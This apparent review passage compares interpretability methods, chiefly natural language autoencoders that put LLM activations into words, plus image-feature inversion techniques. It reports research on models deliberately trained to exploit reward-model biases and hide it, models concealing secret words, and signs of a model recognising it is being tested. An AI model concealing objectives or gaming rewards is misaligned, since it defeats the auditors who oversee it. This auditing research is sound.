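FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

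Descriptions can reach such a score while leaving out information, as the two-number example shows. Suppose the activation is the pair (x₁, x₂) and every description gives the exact sum and nothing else. The best reconstructor then has an average squared error of 1.5, the same as the best image decoder. The total variance is 1 + 3 = 4, so FVE is 1 − 1.5/4 = 0.625. This is within the range reported for the Claude models, even though the descriptions never indicate how the sum is split between x₁ and x₂.

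FVE is a weaker check than re-encoding similarity because an NLA's reconstructor trains alongside the verbaliser and can adapt to the way it uses words, while the studied network used for re-encoding stays fixed. If the verbaliser always wrote "larger" where it should write "smaller", the reconstructor could learn to decode "larger" as "smaller", and FVE would not fall.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE dropped only slightly each time, so it depends mostly on ordinary meaning rather than on hidden patterns in the wording. But all three changes would preserve a consistent misstatement, so the test cannot rule one out.

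### Editing a description to change a rhyme

In the paper's introductory example, Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Earlier work had found that a smaller Claude model considers possible rhymes before starting the second line. The NLA's description of the activation at the line break referred repeatedly to a rabbit and to a humorous verse about an animal, which is consistent with that finding.

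To test this, the researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited description into activations, and subtracting one from the other gave a direction Δ. They then added Δ to the real activation at the line break,

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. Using a difference also cancels any reconstruction error that the two versions share.

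At sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The researchers estimated the success rate at roughly 50%, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructed one had no effect on Opus 4.6, perhaps because its plan matters most in another layer or is spread over several tokens.

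The edit inserted the word that then appeared in the output, so it might have made "mouse" more likely without changing any plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for a random odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, and adding the resulting direction at a single token, produced odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did. This is better evidence that the words correspond to something the model uses. However, the behaviour was fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

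### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The most practical test is an auditing game whose target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers deliberately misaligned. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models (the systems that score answers during training), such as favouring recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

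An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the target and inspected its activations. The agent won if its final report established that the target knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, agents without access to the target's training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not what the habits had in common.

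This is a real gain, though more than four in five audits still failed. It is also unclear how much of the information behind the successful audits came from the activations. The NLA was trained only on generic text, but its verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents. A vague cue in the activation might have been enough for the verbaliser to produce the rest from its weights. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. When agents could search the documents from the first training stage, they did well by searching alone, and adding the NLA did not help.

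Each description of an activation from a Claude model is about 500 tokens long, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Text inversion

The usual objection to verbalisers is text inversion, meaning that a model trained to predict the text around an activation may just rewrite that text, without using the activation to learn anything about the model it came from. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) credits this objection to a 2026 paper by Jakkli and others.

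An NLA's verbaliser does not receive the text, so whatever it gets right about a particular passage must come from the activation or a lucky guess. Work on exact recovery has shown, however, that a hidden state almost always determines the whole prompt. The objection therefore still applies in another form, because a verbaliser could recover part of the prompt and describe that, without adding anything about how the studied model processed it.

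This happens to some extent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some descriptions quoted sentences from the text word for word, although a description is too short to hold the whole context. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) measured the copying in NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Descriptions from a standard NLA repeated an average of 2.8 consecutive tokens from the text. The average rose to 11.2 when the verbaliser received the activations of 12 neighbouring tokens instead of one.

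A reconstructor trained on the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA that received 12 activations. Quoting the text can therefore account for most of the reconstruction score, so a high FVE does not refute the objection.

### One text, three hidden words

Torrielli and colleagues answer the objection by keeping the text the same and changing the model. They fine-tuned three versions of each of four open models. Each version was trained to hint at one secret word, "moon", "ship" or "snow", without ever using it. The NLAs had been trained only on the original models, so their weights contained nothing about the secret words. Four prompts asked for the secret word, and none contained any of the three.

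The researchers then looked at tokens that were identical for all three versions of a model. Descriptions contained the version's own word at 12% to 25% of these positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. The text was the same, so the difference must have come from the activations.

This is strong evidence that an NLA can reveal something about a model that is absent from the text. But fine-tuning had given each model an unusually simple secret, and the descriptions at most positions did not reveal it. The descriptions were also misleading about where the word came from. One prompt asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" For the "moon" version of Gemma-3-12B, the description presented the text as trivia about the moon, and for the "ship" version as a list of word associations for "ship". Both descriptions gave useful clues about the model but misdescribed the prompt.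 A reader who saw only the first description would probably conclude that the prompt had mentioned the moon.

Since most positions are uninformative, Torrielli and colleagues also studied which ones to describe. They generated 4.7 million descriptions of transcripts containing concealment or attempts to hijack the model with planted instructions, and counted a transcript as a success if at least one description was relevant. Simply ranking positions by where they fall in the conversation, such as in the user's message or in the formatting before the reply, usually worked better than using signals from the model's computation. On three of four datasets, describing the top 5% of positions achieved at least 95.8% of the success rate of describing them all. On one of those three, random selection did equally well because most positions were relevant.

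### When descriptions are more useful than the text

Bazzani and Mossing addressed the objection differently, by comparing descriptions with the text itself. They chose three facts about a writer that a language model might use for prediction but has little practice in reporting: the age group of a blogger, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They removed documents that revealed the answer. Qwen3-8B then guessed each attribute, either from the document or from descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random places in the document. They used 32 wordings of each question.

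For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B guessed more accurately from the descriptions than from the document. A partial copy of a document should not be more useful than the document itself, so the descriptions contained more than copied text.

The text did nonetheless contain the information, since Claude Opus 4.8 inferred the attributes from it much more accurately than Qwen3-8B did. Bazzani and Mossing conclude that Qwen3-8B represents these facts but cannot report them when asked. That seems likely, but the verbaliser may have contributed. The verbaliser's warm start used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, and could have taught it to draw conclusions about writers that Qwen3-8B would not have drawn. Qwen3-8B also had eight descriptions of each activation to combine. Training a copy of the model on the same summaries, but giving it the text instead of the activation, would help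 separate these explanations.

The evidence is less favourable for questions about why a model behaved as it did. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which Karvonen and others tried to predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including NLAs, did no better than reading the transcript alone.

Training for longer does not reliably help. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, results improved on every evaluation over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. By round 500, reconstruction was still improving, but the descriptions had become worse at revealing a book's period and the technique behind an answer to a mathematics problem, possibly because details useful to a person had given way to details more useful to the reconstructor.

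### Fine-tuned copies and differences between activations

Someone auditing a fine-tuned model often also has the original and wants to know what fine-tuning changed. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) investigated whether an NLA for the original model could help, using the same four open models as Torrielli and colleagues.

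They first checked that verbalisers respond sensibly to arithmetic on activations. In the classic example, "king" − "man" + "woman" should give something close to "queen". Over 30,176 combinations of this kind, the description contained the expected word 80% to 87% of the time when the activations came from the words themselves, and almost never contained the subtracted word. Association with the added words does not fully explain this, because the combination still led to the expected word 77% to 82% of the time in cases where the activation of "woman" alone, or its equivalent, never did.

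They then measured reconstruction on 20 fine-tuned copies of each model, each concealing a different word. The table gives the average change in FVE compared with the original model:

| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts about the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.075 | −0.309 |

An NLA can thus often work on lightly fine-tuned copies of its model without further training. FVE fell the most for Llama, but it had started higher, and the Llama copies still scored about as well as the original Qwen model. However, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on a programming model from the same family that had undergone heavy retraining on another 5.5 trillion tokens.

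A higher FVE did not mean that more secrets were recovered. In Torrielli and colleagues' test on identical text, Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest recovery rate of the four models, just below Llama.

To isolate what fine-tuning had changed, Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation for the same token. The verbaliser's descriptions of these differences revealed the secret word for most of the copies. The method worked best at positions before the user's message. Activations there depend only on the fixed opening of the conversation, so an auditor could find the secret without a special prompt and before the model generated anything. The results for "book" and "song" were less convincing because those words also appeared often in descriptions of copies with other secrets.

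Broader changes were harder to describe. Three copies of Qwen2.5-7B had learned to give harmful advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports. An AI agent used the output of each method to work out what had changed, and a grader marked its conclusions from 1 to 5. The conclusions averaged 2.67 with NLAs, 3.18 with a verbaliser trained to answer questions, and 3.55 with a method that combines several simpler readings of the difference. An agent that could only question the two models averaged 1.80. The NLA descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of the text, a pattern learned in training, and the agent tended to treat these as the main finding.

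The researchers also continued training two NLAs on activation differences, with a bonus for including the right word. On seven copies held out from training, the share of descriptions containing the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Qwen's descriptions also became less likely to mention that the model was concealing something, so rewarding one kind of content can reduce other content that an auditor would want.

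### Invented details

The description of the rabbit couplet also included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. To study such invented details, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check descriptions against the text. Statements about the general theme were correct more often than statements about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a plausible source that the passage did not mention.

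On average, deleting a true statement from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false statement related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated false statement, which makes sense if nearly correct statements help the reconstructor. In the two-number case, a description that puts the sum at 5 when it is 4 leads to a far better estimate than no description. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training, so the descriptions did not become more accurate as reconstruction improved.

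Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more weight to statements that recur at neighbouring tokens, which they found more likely to be true. However, the same verbaliser may make the same mistake about similar activations, so recurrence is not independent confirmation.

Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding accuracy directly. A judge model compared each description with the text and several possible continuations, and its score counted towards the reward. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, since vague statements are less likely to be wrong. Adding the reward only for the final 50 rounds made the statements substantially more accurate with little loss of detail. But the judge neither rewarded nor penalised statements it could not check, including those about the model's inner state, which auditors most need to be accurate.

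The two-stage method of Zhao and colleagues is also designed to reduce invented content. A decoder reconstructs the source text from the activation, and another model answers questions using the reconstruction. Preference training favours reconstructions that preserve general meaning, details, names and numbers. In a test on 250 one-sentence clinical summaries, the decoder invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for three verbalisers that answer questions directly from the activation. The comparison did not include NLAs.

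It recovered the correct name in only 3% of cases, so it mostly avoided mistakes by leaving names out. The improvement more likely comes from the two-stage design than from the preference training, because the rate of invention was already 6% before that training. The two-stage design does not push the decoder to answer a question about something it cannot recover. Preference training also made some facts less reliable. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as for a model with no information about the patient.

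### Identification without explanation

Šekrst and Geld argue that there is a more basic problem than invented details, because a description can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it without explaining what the activation does. They imagine a description with two parts: the activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the vocabulary alone. The statement about purpose could then be false, and changing it would affect the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed activation.

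A verbaliser could add the same false explanation to every description. The reconstructor would learn to ignore it, and FVE would stay the same.

Changing "rabbit" or "reward" in a description changed the model's behaviour predictably, which seems to count against this view. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited description gives a different activation, and that adding the difference between the two activations shows only that this activation affects the output. In the reward experiment, it could encode a belief about rewards, the instructions in the prompt, or a tendency towards certain answers. They also point out that the evidence came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score.

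They are right about the score. Their criticism is weaker when applied to how people use NLAs, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means. In one case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the model switched to it. This led the team to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. That discovery doesn't depend on whether each description was accurate.

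Šekrst and Geld's best point is that such checks are missing where people most want to use NLAs. Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents its situation as a test. Anthropic reports that descriptions showed signs of this on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate changed as expected when researchers made prompts more realistic or adjusted the model's activations, but a representation of benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. One phrase counted as awareness, "Consistent with swebench task format", shows that the model recognised the benchmark but not necessarily that it concluded it was being tested.

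*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) offers a more limited description that is easier to test. Its method, Concept Lens, proposes short phrases such as "black hole", uses the studied model to compute a representation of each, and ranks the phrases by how well they match the activation. On 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts in each of five models, an unstated intermediate concept ranked in the top ten in 36.6% or 54.5% of cases, depending on the method that supplied the initial clues. Most failures occurred because Concept Lens never proposed the right phrase. Swapping one concept's representation for another's shifted the models' answers in the expected direction, which tests each concept without relying on a trained reconstructor. Because the prompt itself helps generate the candidates, a plausible list of phrases is evidence about the activation only after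 the ranking and the swap have tested it.

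## How the approaches compare on realism, faithfulness and cost

The approaches are used to answer different questions, so no single score can rank them all. The table also includes pixel search and gradient-guided diffusion, which still use gradients for every query. The timings come from different papers and hardware, so only large differences mean much.

| Approach | Question it answers | What it needs | Where its realism comes from | Cost beforehand | Cost per query | Typical failure |
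|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | What excites the feature, or has the same representation? | Gradients | A hand-made penalty | None | Seconds to minutes | Unnatural pictures that depend on the starting point |
| Real examples | What excites the feature in a dataset? | A dataset | The examples are real | One pass over the dataset for all features | A lookup | Shows things that merely occur alongside the cause |
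| Backward projection | Which details of this input could have excited the feature? | Gradients, source input | The source input | None | One forward and one backward pass | Hardly changes when the feature does |
| Closed-form inversion | What does the feature look like when traced back through this input's computation? | Gradients, source input, calibration images | The source input's derivatives | About 4,000 images; 0.8 to 25 GiB of matrices | 0.06 to 0.37 s | Shows whichever image supplied the derivatives |
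| Trained decoder | What does the representation retain? | Representations paired with images | The decoder's training | Training for each layer | About 5 ms | Blur or invented detail |
| Sampling from a vector | What does the vector leave open? | A trained generator | The generator's training | Training the generator | One sampling run per image | Samples that do not match the vector |
| Sampling from a feature map | Which natural images does the network represent similarly? | A diffusion model and a trained side network | The diffusion model | 90 to 120 GPU-hours | About 4 s | Right subject, but little that is specific to the network |
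| Gradient-guided diffusion | Which natural images excite the feature or match the representation? | Gradients, a diffusion model | The diffusion model | None | 96 s to several hours | Limited to what the diffusion model tends to produce |
| Text recovery | Which text produced this vector? | Access to the encoder, usually trained models | A language model | Up to about 300 GPU-hours | About 30 to 90 s for two of the methods | Plausible but wrong details |
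| Description in words | What does the activation stand for? | Two trained copies of the model | Not applicable | A day and a half on 16 GPUs for one 27-billion-parameter model | Up to about 500 tokens of text | False statements |

The fastest way to visualise features depends on how many there are. Based on Zhou and colleagues' timings, at four images per feature, scanning ImageNet for the images that activate each feature most strongly is faster than their guided diffusion for more than 11 features. Guided diffusion would take about seven months for 49,152 features, the number in one of the FLUX dictionaries.

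Calibration is the most computationally demanding part of closed-form inversion. It can often be reused for new kinds of photographs, but not for a retrained network. Shu found that using matrices calibrated on a different dataset lowered the average pixel cosine from 0.937 to 0.932 for ResNet-18, and from 0.721 to 0.662 for ViT-B/32. Correcting the signal at more places in the network can improve the pictures but takes longer. In ResNet-18, correcting it at 49 places instead of 9 raised the pixel cosine from 0.929 to 0.963 and halved LPIPS, while the time per image rose from 54 to 75 milliseconds.

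### An uneven head-to-head test

In the paper on Local Adjoint Correctors, Shu compared five methods on four networks and five sets of photographs, measuring how closely each result resembled the source image. These are the scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, multiplied by 100:

| Method | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Local Adjoint Correctors | 41.7 | 43.0 |
| Up-convolutional decoder | 15.9 | 89.3 |
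| Preimage search, adversarially resistant network | 7.6 | 105.2 |
| Preimage search | 7.5 | 99.0 |
| Raw gradient | 4.8 | 109.5 |

The correctors easily outperform the decoder, but they use more information. The decoder, of the type that Dosovitskiy and Brox introduced in 2015, receives only the representation. The correctors also use the network's derivatives at the source image, which can contain far more detail about that image than the representation does.

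The earlier example of h = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 shows how much this can matter. The derivatives alone gave a result that pointed exactly towards the source, although h contains no information about direction. If all directions are equally likely, the best squared-error decoder must return (0, 0), the average of every input with the same h. The decoder therefore recovers no direction, even though it makes no worse use of h.

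The decoder can learn what photographs usually look like, while the correctors can only adjust contrast and brightness. This advantage may explain why the decoder did much better on narrower datasets than on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, its SSIM was 43.5 on both bird and pet photographs and 15.9 on ImageNet.

Neither preimage search nor the raw gradient was designed to recover the source. The search in the resistant network also used different weights, so it inverted a different representation.

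A fairer comparison would include the derivative swap, which Shu reports only for the later closed-form method. In that test, ResNet-18's pictures changed with the derivatives, so the derivatives may also explain much of the correctors' lead.

Which method comes closest to the source can depend on the measure used. For pet photographs in the other three networks, the decoder had the better SSIM and the correctors the better LPIPS. With DenseNet-121, for example, the decoder scored 41.9 on SSIM against the correctors' 34.9, but 77.9 on LPIPS, where lower is better, against their 63.8. Scores also vary with the set-up. The raw gradient's SSIM for pets with ResNet-50 is 3.5 in the main comparison but 11.9 in another test in the same paper, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

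### When resizing the pictures reverses the result

The photographs in the CIFAR-100 dataset are only 32 by 32 pixels. Shu enlarged them to 224 by 224 for a ResNet-18, inverted their representations, and scored the results at both sizes. In a separate experiment, Shu trained the classifier, correctors and decoder on the images at their original size.

| Test | SSIM, correctors | SSIM, decoder | LPIPS, correctors | LPIPS, decoder |
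|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs scored at 224 pixels | 0.329 | 0.603 | 0.952 | 0.677 |
| The same outputs scored at 32 pixels | 0.444 | 0.275 | 0.476 | 0.560 |
| Separate training at 32 pixels | 0.703 | 0.197 | 0.423 | 0.616 |

The first two rows use the same outputs, but the winner changes on both measures. A likely reason is that enlarging a small photograph makes it very smooth. SSIM usually compares windows about 11 pixels wide, and when the photograph is enlarged to 224 pixels, each window covers fewer than two of the original pixels in each direction. A smooth picture from the decoder can match most of these windows well, while any fine texture from the correctors counts as an error. Shrinking the pictures removes much of that texture and makes each window cover about a third of the image's width, so the arrangement of the subject has more effect on the score.

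Shu enlarged the photographs with three different methods. The SSIM ranking reversed with all three, with the decoder ahead at 224 pixels and the correctors ahead at 32. The LPIPS ranking at 224 pixels varied with the method.

Shu gives more weight to the original size, which makes sense if the aim is to recover the photograph. But if the aim is to show what the network processed, texture that was not in the enlarged image is still an error, because the network received that image. A benchmark therefore has to set the scoring size in advance and justify it.

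Shu found a similar disagreement when using the correctors' class pictures as maps of an image's important parts. On bird photographs, the map's brightest point fell on the bird 88.8% of the time, against 70.5% for the best of three standard heatmap methods. But the correctors' maps overlapped least with the bird's full outline, scoring 0.319 against 0.576 for the best heatmap. A map that picks out a few distinctive details will do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

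### Why the measures disagree

The two-number example, with h = x₁ + x₂ and a source input of (2, 2), shows how three common standards can rank the same answers differently. The last column is the sum of the squared distances of x₁ and x₂ from their means, with each distance measured in standard deviations. A lower value means a more typical input.

| Answer to h = 4 | Cosine with the source | Sum after re-encoding | Distance from typical inputs |
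|---|---|---|---|
| Raw backpropagation: (4, 4) | 1.00 | 8 | 21.3 |
| Average preimage: (1, 3) | 0.89 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Real example: (0.6, 3.3) | 0.82 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| One preimage search: (4, 0) | 0.71 | 4 | 16.0 |

Raw backpropagation gives the result most like the source but ranks last on the other two measures. The input found by search matches h perfectly, but it is unusual and the least like the source.

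None of the three columns measures how well a person could predict h for a new input. Someone who saw only (1, 3) and (0.6, 3.3) might conclude that h depends on the second number alone. Seeing the unrealistic (4, 0) as well would correct that mistake. In the Tübingen experiments, whether photographs helped people more than optimised images also depended on what they had to predict.

Real networks show the same disagreements. In a diagnostic test of closed-form inversion on ResNet-18, Shu supplied the true activations from above at every step. This raised the pixel cosine with the source by only 0.001, but it raised re-encoding similarity from 0.652 to 0.757, so the network represented the pictures noticeably more like the photograph. For the averaged last-layer vector of EfficientNet-B0, the pixel cosine was 0.26 and the re-encoding similarity was −0.17, which means the network's response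 to the picture pointed slightly away from the target.

A raw score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. ViT-B/32's re-encoding similarity is only about 0.25, but a correct pair scored higher than a random pair about 95% of the time. The pictures therefore retain something specific to their targets, even though they are far from being preimages.

Realism scores can also improve when images resemble their source. Neukirch and colleagues report an FID of about 29 for images generated from class names, and between 7 and 12 for images generated from full feature maps. The feature maps came from the same photographs that served as the FID reference set, so matching their backgrounds, colours and layouts improves the score even if each image looks no more natural. Neukirch and colleagues also chose the generator's guidance strength that gave the best FID on validation photographs.

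The apparent gap between networks can depend on how strict the measure is. SwinV2 led ResNet-50 by 18 percentage points in top-label matches, but by eight (95% against 87%) when Neukirch and colleagues counted a match if the original label was anywhere in the top five.

Results also vary by dataset. With closed-form inversion, ConvNeXt-B had a higher pixel cosine than ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, but on pet photographs it scored 0.288 and ViT-B/32 scored 0.759. Shu used separately trained networks for each dataset, so the reversal may be due to the networks as well as the photographs.

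### Five controls

Five controls can help identify where a picture's content comes from. In the table, a dash means the main studies of an approach do not appear to include the control, though other studies may. "Partly" marks a related or limited test.

| Approach | Swap the source input | Randomise the network | Use an empty or random feature | Score with another network | Draw repeated samples |
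|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real examples | Not applicable | – | Yes | – | Partly |
| Backward projection | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | Not applicable |
| Local Adjoint Correctors | – | – | – | Partly | Partly |
| Source-grounded closed-form inversion | Yes | – | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Trained decoders | Not applicable | – | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Sampling from a vector | Partly | – | Partly | – | Yes |
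| Sampling from a feature map | Not applicable | – | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Text recovery | Not applicable | – | Partly | – | Yes |
| Descriptions in words | Partly | – | – | Partly | Partly |

**Swapping the source input** means keeping the feature's activations from one image and taking everything else from another. It matters most for methods that reuse the forward pass, because it shows which of the two inputs the picture depends on. Decoders receive only the feature's activations from the source, so there is nothing to swap. For verbalisers, the closest equivalent is to keep the text the same and change the model, as Torrielli and colleagues did with their secret words.

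**Randomising the network** tests whether a result depends on what the network learned. The best-known example is guided backpropagation, which failed the original version of this test. For a decoder, the control requires training a new decoder on the randomised network. Random layers can preserve much of an image, and untrained transformers almost always preserve the whole prompt, so a good reconstruction would not be a failure. The result would be a baseline for how much of the reconstruction does not depend on the network's training. The dashes in this column are therefore the most serious gap in the table.

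**An empty or random feature** shows what a method produces when there is little or nothing to visualise. With a generator, the output shows what the prior supplies. Neukirch and colleagues ran a version of this test by replacing the feature map with a class name. Source-grounded inversion always returns zero for a zero representation, so a random representation with realistic values would be more informative. The equivalent test for retrieval uses a random direction, which gave opposite results in BERT and AlexNet.

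**Scoring with another network** can reveal images that score well only on the network under study. For example, CLIP failed to recognise most DeepInversion images. LPIPS is a limited form of this check because it measures similarity to the source image, not whether a feature is present. A high score from a second network may show only that the subject is recognisable, as in Neukirch and colleagues' cross-network test.

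**Repeated samples** show how much of a picture is due to chance. In Shu's preimage searches, the average cosine between pictures from three random starts was only 0.10. A method that always returns the same picture for a query needs a different test, such as repeating its calibration or training. When Shu recalibrated closed-form inversion on different photographs, the average pixel cosine had a standard deviation of only 0.0003 for ResNet-18 and 0.005 for ViT-B/32. A stable method can still be unfaithful, because it could return the wrong image's content just as consistently.

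### A common criterion for visualisation

The distributional view of Zhou and colleagues can also provide a common standard for comparing methods. If two methods produce images with the same average activation, the better method is the one whose images have the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from natural images.

Retrieval does worse by this standard than Zhou and colleagues' solution. In the two-number example, h has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. To get an average h of 4, retrieval would keep every input with h above about 3.14, or 5.8% of the data. The divergence from the full distribution is −log(0.058), or about 2.85. Zhou and colleagues' solution gets the same average by weighting every input by exp(h), with a divergence of only 2.

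A cut-off can provably never do better than this kind of weighting at the same average activation. Every input retrieved with a cut-off is still real, but the set excludes all inputs with weaker responses. The examples also tend to gather just above the cut-off, and here half have an h between 3.14 and 3.8.

Changing the cut-off slightly can replace many examples. In a two-dimensional test at one activation level, a small change in the target altered the retrieved distribution about twice as much as the weighted one. This agrees with the advice to sample examples at many activation levels.

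Zhou and colleagues also criticise activation maximisation because it searches for a single extreme image, which may not be typical of the images that activate a feature.

The criterion puts the trade-off between activation and realism on one scale, but it is not a neutral benchmark, because the method proposed with it aims at the distribution that the criterion defines as best. Nobody knows the true probability of a photograph, so the distances could be calculated only in the artificial test. The evaluation on real images had to rely on activations and human ratings. The criterion also applies only to activating features, not to recovering what a representation retains.

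Zimmermann and colleagues' Machine Interpretability Score is another possible common scale. It is closer to the purpose of visualisation because it predicts how well people perform when shown a unit's examples. But it was fitted to human choices between photographs that activate a unit very strongly or very weakly, so using it to compare photographs with generated images would require new human data.
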